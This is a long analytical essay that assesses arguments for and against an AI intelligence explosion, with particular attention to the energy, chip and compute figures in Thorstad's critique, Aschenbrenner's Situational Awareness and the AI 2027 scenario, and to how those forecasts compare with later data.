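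He uses world population to caution that accelerating growth can later level off. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also thinks the positive case is weak. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person meant Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

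Defenders can reply that he has made the claim stronger than it needs to be. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then both at MIRI, described an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. That is still a bold prediction, but it could be true even if growth slowed well before a thousandfold gain. The objection leaves the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, where it probably belonged anyway, but gives no independent reason to think growth would stop at any particular level.

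### Ideas become harder to find

Research often gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first. Thorstad's most striking example is medicine, where a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

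These figures are a serious problem for Bostrom's use of Moore's law. He assumed that computing systems doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Thorstad shows that the effort wasn't constant, but his conclusion that hardware recalcitrance has been rising doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition.

At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three million-fold over those 43 years. The effort for each *doubling* rose 18-fold, but the effort for each extra *transistor* fell by a factor of about 165,000, and Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit. If machines had been doing the research, and their ability had risen in proportion to transistor counts, they would have supplied three million times the effort when 18 times was enough to keep the pace steady, and progress would have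 accelerated enormously. Yudkowsky had already made the central point in 2013, that Intel's research spending was growing exponentially but the power of its chips was growing faster.

That calculation assumes that doubling the number of transistors doubles research ability, which Thorstad rightly denies. But it still shows that an explosion is possible even if ideas get much harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability to do research. Growing difficulty would therefore slow an explosion, but could prevent one only if AI research turns out to be more like drug discovery than chip development.

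### Bottlenecks

The steps in a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If a computer does nine-tenths of a job instantly and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets done only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to the physical side of AI. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and a great deal of electricity, and it isn't plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

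Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system can look for a way around an obstacle. Uranium bricks can't counteract a rod that absorbs neutrons, but an AI that couldn't get new chips could put more effort into improving its code. A fixed tenth of the work might also shrink if the AI found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

Neither side settles how much of the work would be hard to speed up, but the objection is a strong argument for a speed limit. Thorstad says at one point that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an explosion, but his example supports only a slowdown. At ten times the normal pace, a decade of research would still take only a year, which is fast enough for many of the forecasts that worry the AI-risk communities. That pace would be too slow for Bostrom's quickest scenario, in which the explosion takes minutes, hours or days.

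### Physical limits

Thorstad's fourth objection comes closest to the usual complaint about energy. Packing more transistors into a chip increases the power that has to pass through it, and the chip will overheat without better technology. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects increasingly interfere with their operation. He expects every route to better AI to run into similar limits, and growth to slow while engineers look for alternatives.

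This is convincing evidence about Moore's law. But Yudkowsky had avoided relying on Moore's law, because waiting years for the next generation of chips would be a poor strategy for an AI that could improve its code in the meantime. Bostrom's overhang argument doesn't depend on it either. Both writers assume that existing chips can do a lot more than they do now, and a limit on the size of transistors doesn't show that this assumption is wrong.

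Physical limits must eventually end an intelligence explosion, and could slow one much earlier. To show that these limits would prevent superintelligence, a critic would also need to estimate how much computing it requires and how much the world can provide. Thorstad gives neither estimate, so even if he is right that an explosion won't happen, his argument doesn't establish whether a shortage of electricity would be the reason.

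### More computing, less gain

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad thinks few people would believe. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

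But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The results don't show whether research ability behaves more like the rating or more like the odds.

Software complicates the comparison further. Yudkowsky noted that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had an Elo rating of about 2,700, while a later program running on an ordinary PC processor reached about 3,200. His comparison of their speeds is unreliable, because Deep Blue did much of its work on special chess chips that a FLOP count leaves out. Even so, better programs clearly contributed a lot to the improvement.

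Thorstad invited defenders to produce a measure of performance that had risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced after his paper came out, is one candidate, but it is disputed, and computing power was also growing exponentially over the same period. The objection defeats the simple idea that doubling computing power doubles intelligence. It does not defeat the broader argument, but it puts the burden on defenders to define intelligence and show that gains in it lead to large enough gains in AI research.

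### Has anyone seen it happen?

El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good described the process, there have been "exactly zero instances" of it. Experiments in self-improvement tend to make modest gains for a cycle or two and then level off, and human researchers made all the major advances in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

The two graphs El Louadi offers in support are weak evidence. He made the first, which appears to show no sudden acceleration in AI progress up to 2025, by using a standard formula to convert growth in training compute into expected performance. A line calculated from compute alone can't show an acceleration caused by AI improving its own software. The second graph compares rising research spending, from $52 billion to $250 billion a year, with falling annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those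 gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink as AI systems approached the maximum score of 100%.

More recent evidence makes part of El Louadi's case out of date. METR's 2026 estimate of Anthropic's acceleration implies that AI had raised the company's pace by a factor of about 1.8. The estimate is very uncertain but hard to reconcile with his claim that progress depends entirely on resources that humans control. He acknowledged that data ending in 2025 couldn't rule out a later acceleration.

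His narrower claim, that nobody has observed "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement", still holds. An intelligence explosion would require the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Anthropic still has human researchers and has been adding chips, so METR's figure can't show how much of the acceleration would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

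## Situational Awareness and the hundred-gigawatt cluster

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page collection of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) tried to estimate how many power stations an intelligence explosion would need, which Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never done. He argued that AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence would probably follow by the end of the decade. If trends held, he expected the largest training cluster (the set of chips that trains a single model) to draw 100 GW by about 2030, more than a fifth of what the United States generates.

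Aschenbrenner had worked as a researcher at OpenAI for about a year before it fired him, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted his roots in effective altruism. He has since made the essays the investment thesis of a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). He therefore profits if other people share his view, which is a good reason to check his calculations.

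### The cluster table

The essay on hardware, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts think OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so Aschenbrenner multiplied that compute by ten every two years.

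| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost to build | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

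The power column assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, less than the 1.4 an actual H100 draws, because newer chips are more efficient. A cluster drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, while the US produces about 4,250 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

The largest cluster would account for only part of AI's electricity use and investment. Aschenbrenner guessed that all the world's AI chips together would use the equivalent of 5% of US electricity production in 2026, 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030, when annual investment would be about $8 trillion. These figures are probably the best place to start for anyone who thinks he assumes too much energy.

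### Where the power would come from

Aschenbrenner thought power would be a tighter constraint than chips, and that natural gas was the obvious solution. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced 36 billion cubic feet a day. He estimated that this gas could generate just under 150 GW in ordinary generators, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which also use the turbines' waste heat. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year.

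The arithmetic in *Situational Awareness* is slightly off. It assumes that a new well yields 0.01 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so 1,200 wells would yield 12 billion, enough for 50 to 83 GW at its own conversion rates. The full 100 GW would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells, which the same 40 rigs could drill in 12 to 20 months. That is still quick, so the conclusion that drilling wouldn't be the main obstacle holds.

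The turbines are a more serious problem. Aschenbrenner called them the harder part, but he thought the gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant took around two years to build. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that waiting times for the largest gas turbines later reached six years. With a six-year wait, a company that ordered a turbine in 2026 would get it in 2032. Aschenbrenner had also called the barriers to building in America "entirely self-made", by which he meant climate commitments and slow permits. A shortage of turbine factories is a different kind of barrier, and changing the permit rules wouldn't remove it quickly.

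### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner based his date for AGI on a different calculation. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measured how much effective compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then asked whether the next four years would bring a similar increase.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
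| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote colleague |

If algorithms supply 2 of the 5 orders of magnitude, hardware has to supply the other 3, which is the top of Aschenbrenner's range. Those 3 orders of magnitude correspond to the 10 GW cluster in the cluster table, which would be needed about a year earlier than the table lists it.

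Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean getting more useful work from a trained model, for example by letting it reason step by step or use a computer. He gave no single figure for the gains but thought they were roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms. The models of 2024 could usefully think for only a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. He compared millions of tokens to months of work. By analogy with a study of the board game Hex, he guessed that letting a model think for 10,000 times as long might improve it as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

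Producing more tokens for each problem reduces the computing needed for training, but it shifts some of the electricity use from training to running the model. A model that produces 10,000 times as many tokens needs at least 10,000 times as much computing for each problem.

The argument's weakest step is from effective compute to ability. Aschenbrenner described GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler, and inferred that another jump of the same size would lead to something like an expert researcher. He admitted that such comparisons are flawed. Even if every trend in the table holds, the table doesn't show how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate a smart high-schooler from an expert researcher.

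Aschenbrenner didn't think compute could keep growing this fast. Once a cluster costs a trillion dollars, he argued, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, and chip designers will have used up the easy gains from specialising their chips for AI. Progress after the early 2030s would then be several times slower. He summed this up as "this decade or bust", meaning that AGI is most likely to arrive while compute is growing unusually fast, and if it doesn't, it "might be a long way out". If he had assumed unlimited resources, he would have had no reason to concentrate so much of the probability in one decade.

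### From automated researchers to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expects most of the progress after AGI to come from algorithms. His calculation starts with the tens of millions of A100-equivalents he expected to be available by 2027. At the prices of the time, about 30 million of them could produce a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving the equivalent of 100 million researchers. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the whole fleet would draw about 12 GW.

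He counted this as roughly a millionfold increase in research effort, but assumed that it would make progress only ten times faster. One year would then bring a decade of algorithmic gains, or 5 orders of magnitude, as large as the jump he expected from GPT-4 to AGI. Superintelligence could then arrive in 2028, or a year or so later if people still had to do some of the research at first. He wrote that algorithmic progress obviously "won't be unbounded", since another 25 orders of magnitude, for example, would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations.

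Aschenbrenner thought the most serious bottleneck was compute for experiments, since 100 million researchers would have to share the same chips. He thought they could get at least ten times as much out of each chip by testing ideas at small scale, avoiding bugs and predicting which experiments were worth running. Colleagues at AI companies told him that better-prepared experiments could save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet contribute little to the leading models, perhaps because they have so few chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had worked on other problems and didn't know what the companies knew. That surely explains some of the gap, but he had no measurement of how much, and his tenfold estimate is still an educated guess.

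*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later Forethought paper, simulates AI progress with compute held constant. The simulations gave a 57% chance of fitting at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance of fitting in at least ten. The paper counts a decade of software progress as about five years of overall progress, so the odds of Aschenbrenner's scenario, a decade of software progress in one year, fall roughly between 18% and 57%.

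### The reply in Nautilus

Nautilus published a critical review, *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the same month. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder probably wrote it, since it contains an accusation of "groupthink" that *Notes on Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness paper* (Rostcheck, 2025) attributes to her.

The reviewer agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI will soon outsmart people and will then be able to improve its own algorithms. She disagrees that an intelligence explosion would follow, because she thinks he underestimates two limits, energy and data.

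She points out that a typical power station supplies about 1 GW, so the 2028 cluster alone would need ten new ones. She also says that AI companies have already used most of the data online, and that what remains is often knowledge in people's heads or facts about physical objects that video can't convey. She reads Aschenbrenner as proposing to send out robots to collect new data and to have robot factories build more robots. But somebody has to mine and transport the materials for the factories, and if more robots do it, those robots have to be built too. Producing much more of one advanced product means producing more of all its components, and much of that work depends on people and on plans that take years to approve. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on planning its next collider. She expects the robot revolution to take decades at best.

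### Which dates the objections affect

Aschenbrenner's AGI date doesn't depend on the 100 GW cluster that the energy objection is about. He wrote that AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, which means at most about 10 GW by his table. In his main scenario, the automated researchers then reach superintelligence in about 2028, two years before anyone finishes the 100 GW cluster. Both dates could still be right even if the reviewer is correct that nobody will build that cluster by 2030.

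But Aschenbrenner also says that companies might use the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run superintelligence. If superintelligence needs 100 GW, it can't arrive before that much power is available, and 2028 is too early. The cluster is also his fallback if AGI turns out to be harder than he expects. A shortage of power would therefore undermine the later part of his forecast much more than the earlier part.

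Her point about data is relevant to 2027, but the *Nautilus* account of Aschenbrenner's solution is wrong. He discussed the shortage of text at length and admitted "a very real chance things stall out". He expected companies to get around it with synthetic data, which AI systems generate, and by letting models learn from practice, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. His solution doesn't involve robots, which he expected to arrive after AI has automated research, when AI systems work out how to control them.

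Progress since 2024 suggests he was right about the shortage of text, at least so far. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score he could cite was about 60%. Dubach reports 94.3% for a Google model in 2026. An exam can't test the practical knowledge the reviewer had in mind, but AI research needs less of that knowledge than most sciences, because researchers can do nearly all of their work on a computer.

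Her argument about robot factories is good, but it concerns the 2030s. When Aschenbrenner wrote that such factories could multiply in an "unconstrained way", he meant that they would no longer be short of workers. He didn't discuss ore, transport or the many suppliers a factory depends on. Shortages of this kind could also delay the 100 GW cluster, as the queue for turbines already shows. They would do much less to slow AI researchers who write software on chips that a company already owns.

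### Colossus 2 and the 2026 forecast

The first two forecasts in Aschenbrenner's table have been very accurate. Leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which matches his figure. For 2026 he forecast 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW and a cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists that site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 946 MW and a cost of $35.8 billion. New Carlisle has slightly more power, but Epoch AI treats Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity.

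The match is slightly less close than it looks. Including cooling raises the 946 MW to about 1.3 GW, at the ratio Epoch AI normally uses for such sites. Epoch's power estimates also have a one-in-five chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Aschenbrenner forecast clusters for training a single model, whereas SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

Still, chips, money and power have been able to grow this fast up to about a gigawatt. The site even runs on gas turbines, which Musk's company installed just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. The compute for the 2027 date also looks roughly on schedule. Epoch AI projects that one site will have the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s in November 2027, 350 times GPT-4's cluster, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more.

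These figures are weak evidence about 2030, because the cluster in the last row would need about 90 times as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2 has. Since August 2024 the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace it would reach 100 million H100-equivalents in spring 2030. But the sites under construction fall behind the trend. Epoch AI projects that the largest will have 3.7 million in January 2028, while the trend would give over 6 million. The most power planned for any site is 2.26 GW, in Wisconsin, which is less than a quarter of the 10 GW that Situational Awareness projects for 2028.

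Companies could still catch up. Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW in under 16 months. Aschenbrenner also noted that the task would be much easier if a company could spread one training run over 100 locations. Each location would then need about 1 GW, which builders have shown they can deliver. No local grid would have to supply all 100 GW, but the country would need just as many turbines.

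Cost is another obstacle. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $3.2 trillion. Cutting that to $1 trillion by 2030 would require compute per dollar to improve by about 34% a year. It improved by only about 12% a year between 2022 and 2026, based on Aschenbrenner's rough figure for GPT-4's cluster.

If the largest cluster in 2030 draws 2.26 GW instead of 100 GW, then with equally efficient chips it would have about 1.6 orders of magnitude less compute than Aschenbrenner forecast. Algorithms improving at the rate he forecast would make up the difference in a little over three years, or longer if the chip shortage also slowed research. If superintelligence does need the hundred-gigawatt cluster, it would be delayed by roughly that long.

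## AI 2027 and its compute budget

*AI 2027* reaches superintelligence in December 2027 on roughly a tenth of the electricity that Aschenbrenner's hundred-gigawatt cluster would use. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, with supplements giving its underlying numbers. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that can replace its best programmers. The story has two endings, and superintelligence arrives in December in the one where the company keeps racing.

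### A hundred million chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean based the projection on two trends. Chips of a given size become about 1.35 times as powerful each year, and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area, so the computing power they produce grows about 2.2-fold a year.

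The AI 2027 compute forecast bases its estimate of chip area on the manufacturing stages likely to run short soonest, which are high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. Silicon wafers were less scarce, since AI chips had used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in 2023. The forecast projects that capacity for both memory and packaging will double every year, then lowers the growth estimate because newer designs are harder to make. After 2027 it projects that wafers will run short too, slowing growth in chip area to about 1.25 times a year. In the scenario, this limit arrives just after OpenBrain has stopped needing many more chips.

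The AI 2027 compute forecast does not include electricity among its bottlenecks. It multiplies the projected number of chips by the watts each would need, which gives 62 GW worldwide at the end of 2027. About 50 GW of that would be in the United States, or some 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Critics are right that the scenario assumes enough power will be available, but the amount is far smaller than "unbounded" suggests.

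In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. That gives it 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 GW. The company spends $100 billion on compute in 2027 and earns $140 billion in revenue, while the world spends $1 trillion on AI data centres. A supplement to the scenario projects costs, revenues and the output of memory factories, which makes it hard to accept El Louadi's complaint that *AI 2027* gives "minimal attention to economics".

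### What OpenBrain does with its chips

Dean also guessed how the company would divide its compute, in percentages:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
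| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

He calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". The biggest change is in experiments. Once AI does the research, there is plenty of labour but few chips to test ideas on, so giving the AI researchers more than 6% of the compute would mostly produce ideas that nobody could test.

Six per cent is still enough to run many copies of the model. Their number and speed depend on memory, because a chip has to store the model and a working record for each copy, and read all of this again for each token. Dean imagined an in-house chip for 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, which leaves room for the records of about 440 copies. The chip then reads 16 terabytes to produce one token for each copy, so at 720 terabytes a second each copy produces 45 tokens a second. If OpenBrain spreads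 the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies, each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second.

By late 2027 he expects better algorithms to have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters, so that OpenBrain can run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. His summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies. If power is divided in the same proportions as compute, the 600,000 superintelligent researchers together draw about 0.6 GW, less than Colossus 2 does now. The experiments need nearly six times as much power as the researchers.

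### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence with no increase in training compute. The superhuman coder in this forecast does the work of the company's best programmer 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human researcher on 5% of its compute.

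For each step, AI 2027 guesses how long humans would need to make the same progress alone with a fixed stock of chips, then adjusts for how much AI would speed up the work. A speed-up of 5 means the company makes five weeks' worth of progress on algorithms in one week.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
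| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

The arithmetic is simple enough to check. If the speed-up rises exponentially from a to b on the way from one milestone to the next, and humans alone would need T years, then

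calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The 19 years of human research shrink to 0.3 years and the 95 years shrink to 0.16 years. Both figures match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

New data centres contribute very little to the 400-fold rise in AI 2027's research speed-up between the first and last quarters of 2027. Over that period, OpenBrain's stock of chips roughly doubles, from 7 million to 15 million H100-equivalents, and the training compute behind its best model doubles from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Experiments get about five times as many chips, but more than half of that increase comes from chips moved from training and serving customers.

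A power shortage that began in mid-2027 would come too late to change the scenario much. A shortage in 2025 or 2026 would matter more, because OpenBrain needs its first 7 million H100-equivalents and a training run about a thousand times the size of GPT-4's before the superhuman coder exists.

The medians are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, even if the superhuman coder arrives on schedule. They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher to take a year instead of four months.

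### The time experiments take

The most important technical objection is that however fast AI writes code, it will still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of this. They think superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster. Most of that gain would come from using chips better: putting them all on the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before a run.

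Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-up of 25 for the superhuman researcher starts from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who typically thought they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies uses more compute, and from that estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so the real gain is about 30 × 0.22, or 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having many more researchers and by 2.5 for all of them being as good as the best, and roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

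This is thin evidence for such an important number. A survey of five people at AI companies, after similar adjustments, gave a speed-up of 24. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the method behind their figure of 5, they got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They may well have been right, but that doesn't inspire much confidence in the 5.

The later speed-ups depend on research taste. Eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors, typically estimated that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed a factor of 3.25 in that estimate to choosing better experiments. They assumed that AI could surpass the best human by two more jumps of that size, which multiplies the speed-up by about ten.

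If waiting for experiments holds the speed-up at 25x, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of six months, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2032. That is still soon by most standards, and new chips built over those four years would probably bring the date forward.

A chip shortage has a milder effect in this model. If research with a tenth of the compute runs at 40% of its original speed, halving OpenBrain's chips would slow its research by about a quarter, and ten months of work would take thirteen. The 40% figure comes from people describing their own work, and nobody knows whether it holds for a company with half a million AI researchers.

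Some critics apply Amdahl's law, the point about bottlenecks that Thorstad also makes. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI with better research taste could learn more from each experiment, so the company would need fewer. This answers the strict version of the argument well, but it makes the forecast depend even more on those eight friends.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that the acceleration would last. The disagreement is over r, the number of times the AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Erdil and Barnett put r near or below 1 once they allow for the compute and data that research needs. Davidson's estimate at the time was 1.2, while the takeoff forecast implies about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the lower estimates don't count new abilities fully, because they are based on how efficiently a company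 can reproduce old ones. In their alternative case, r is 2.3, the 19 years of human research become 60, and the four months become eleven.

### titotal's critique

The takeoff forecast starts from March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) makes the case for that date by extrapolating METR's time horizons and separately estimating how far AI would still be from real research work after mastering a set of research tests.

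A physicist who writes as titotal went through the AI 2027 timeline model line by line and argued that it had neither a strong theory behind it nor a good fit to past data (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025). Many different curves fit the same few measurements of time horizons, and the model put a lot of weight on one that shoots upwards. When run backwards, it also poorly matched the horizons and research speed-ups of earlier years.

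The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) attributed much of the poor match to a bug in how the code calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing it made the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but stood by the steep curve, and now thought its 45% weight on such curves was too low. One of its reasons is that the skills needed for long projects carry over to even longer ones, so going from a thousand-year task to a two-thousand-year task should be easier than going from one minute to two. The group also requires an AI to finish each task as quickly as a human colleague would, on a proportionate share of the company's compute, so an AI can't reach a long horizon just by using more chips.

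The two sides also disagree about whether such a model is worth having. titotal declined to offer another date and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume some date, even if only by ignoring the question. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make any particular model reliable. After the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group calls changes of this kind normal, but two years is a large shift for a scenario named after a specific year.

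The AI Futures Project attributes the three-to-five-year delay in the December 2025 replacement model largely to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Such a delay eases the energy problem because it gives builders more time to supply the chips that OpenBrain needs at the start.

### How the predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%, but progress varied widely between measures. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached $20 billion in annualised revenue, slightly more than predicted. METR's time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve Lifland and Kokotajlo had published, but that curve contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the pair's model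 that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A comment from the graders' side on the blog Second Thoughts attributes most of the low score to a change of mind about how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Since METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues have judged the same measure to be ahead of the scenario.

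In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated that, at 65% of AI 2027's pace, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of roughly six months to a year.

### Checking the chips and the power

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace". Seven of the fifteen predictions they graded were about compute growth, so they averaged the results by category to stop it from dominating the score. Counting each prediction equally would have raised the mean to 75%.

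Outside estimates agree with the forecast about the chips. The comparison below uses OpenAI to represent OpenBrain, as the forecast does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute a developer uses, including what it rents, so its figures and the forecast's measure much the same thing.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | Over 15 million |
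| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100-equivalents | 386,000 |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | About $17 billion |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| OpenAI's power, end of 2026 | About 4 GW | 5 to 6 GW |
| OpenAI's power, end of 2027 | About 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW |

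The world total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and OpenAI's chip counts come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The spending figures and the later power figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026). The figures for 2026 and 2027 are plans or forecasts, some of them OpenAI's own, so they show what the company intends rather than what has been built.

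AI 2027's power forecast looks too low. Dean allowed 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025, including cooling and other data-centre loads. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity that year at 1.9 GW, or about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, roughly 50% more. If that gap persisted, the world's 100 million H100-equivalents would need over 90 GW at the end of 2027 instead of 62. At that 2027 rate, 12 GW would run about 13 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI could still come fairly close to the 15 to 20 million forecast for OpenBrain.

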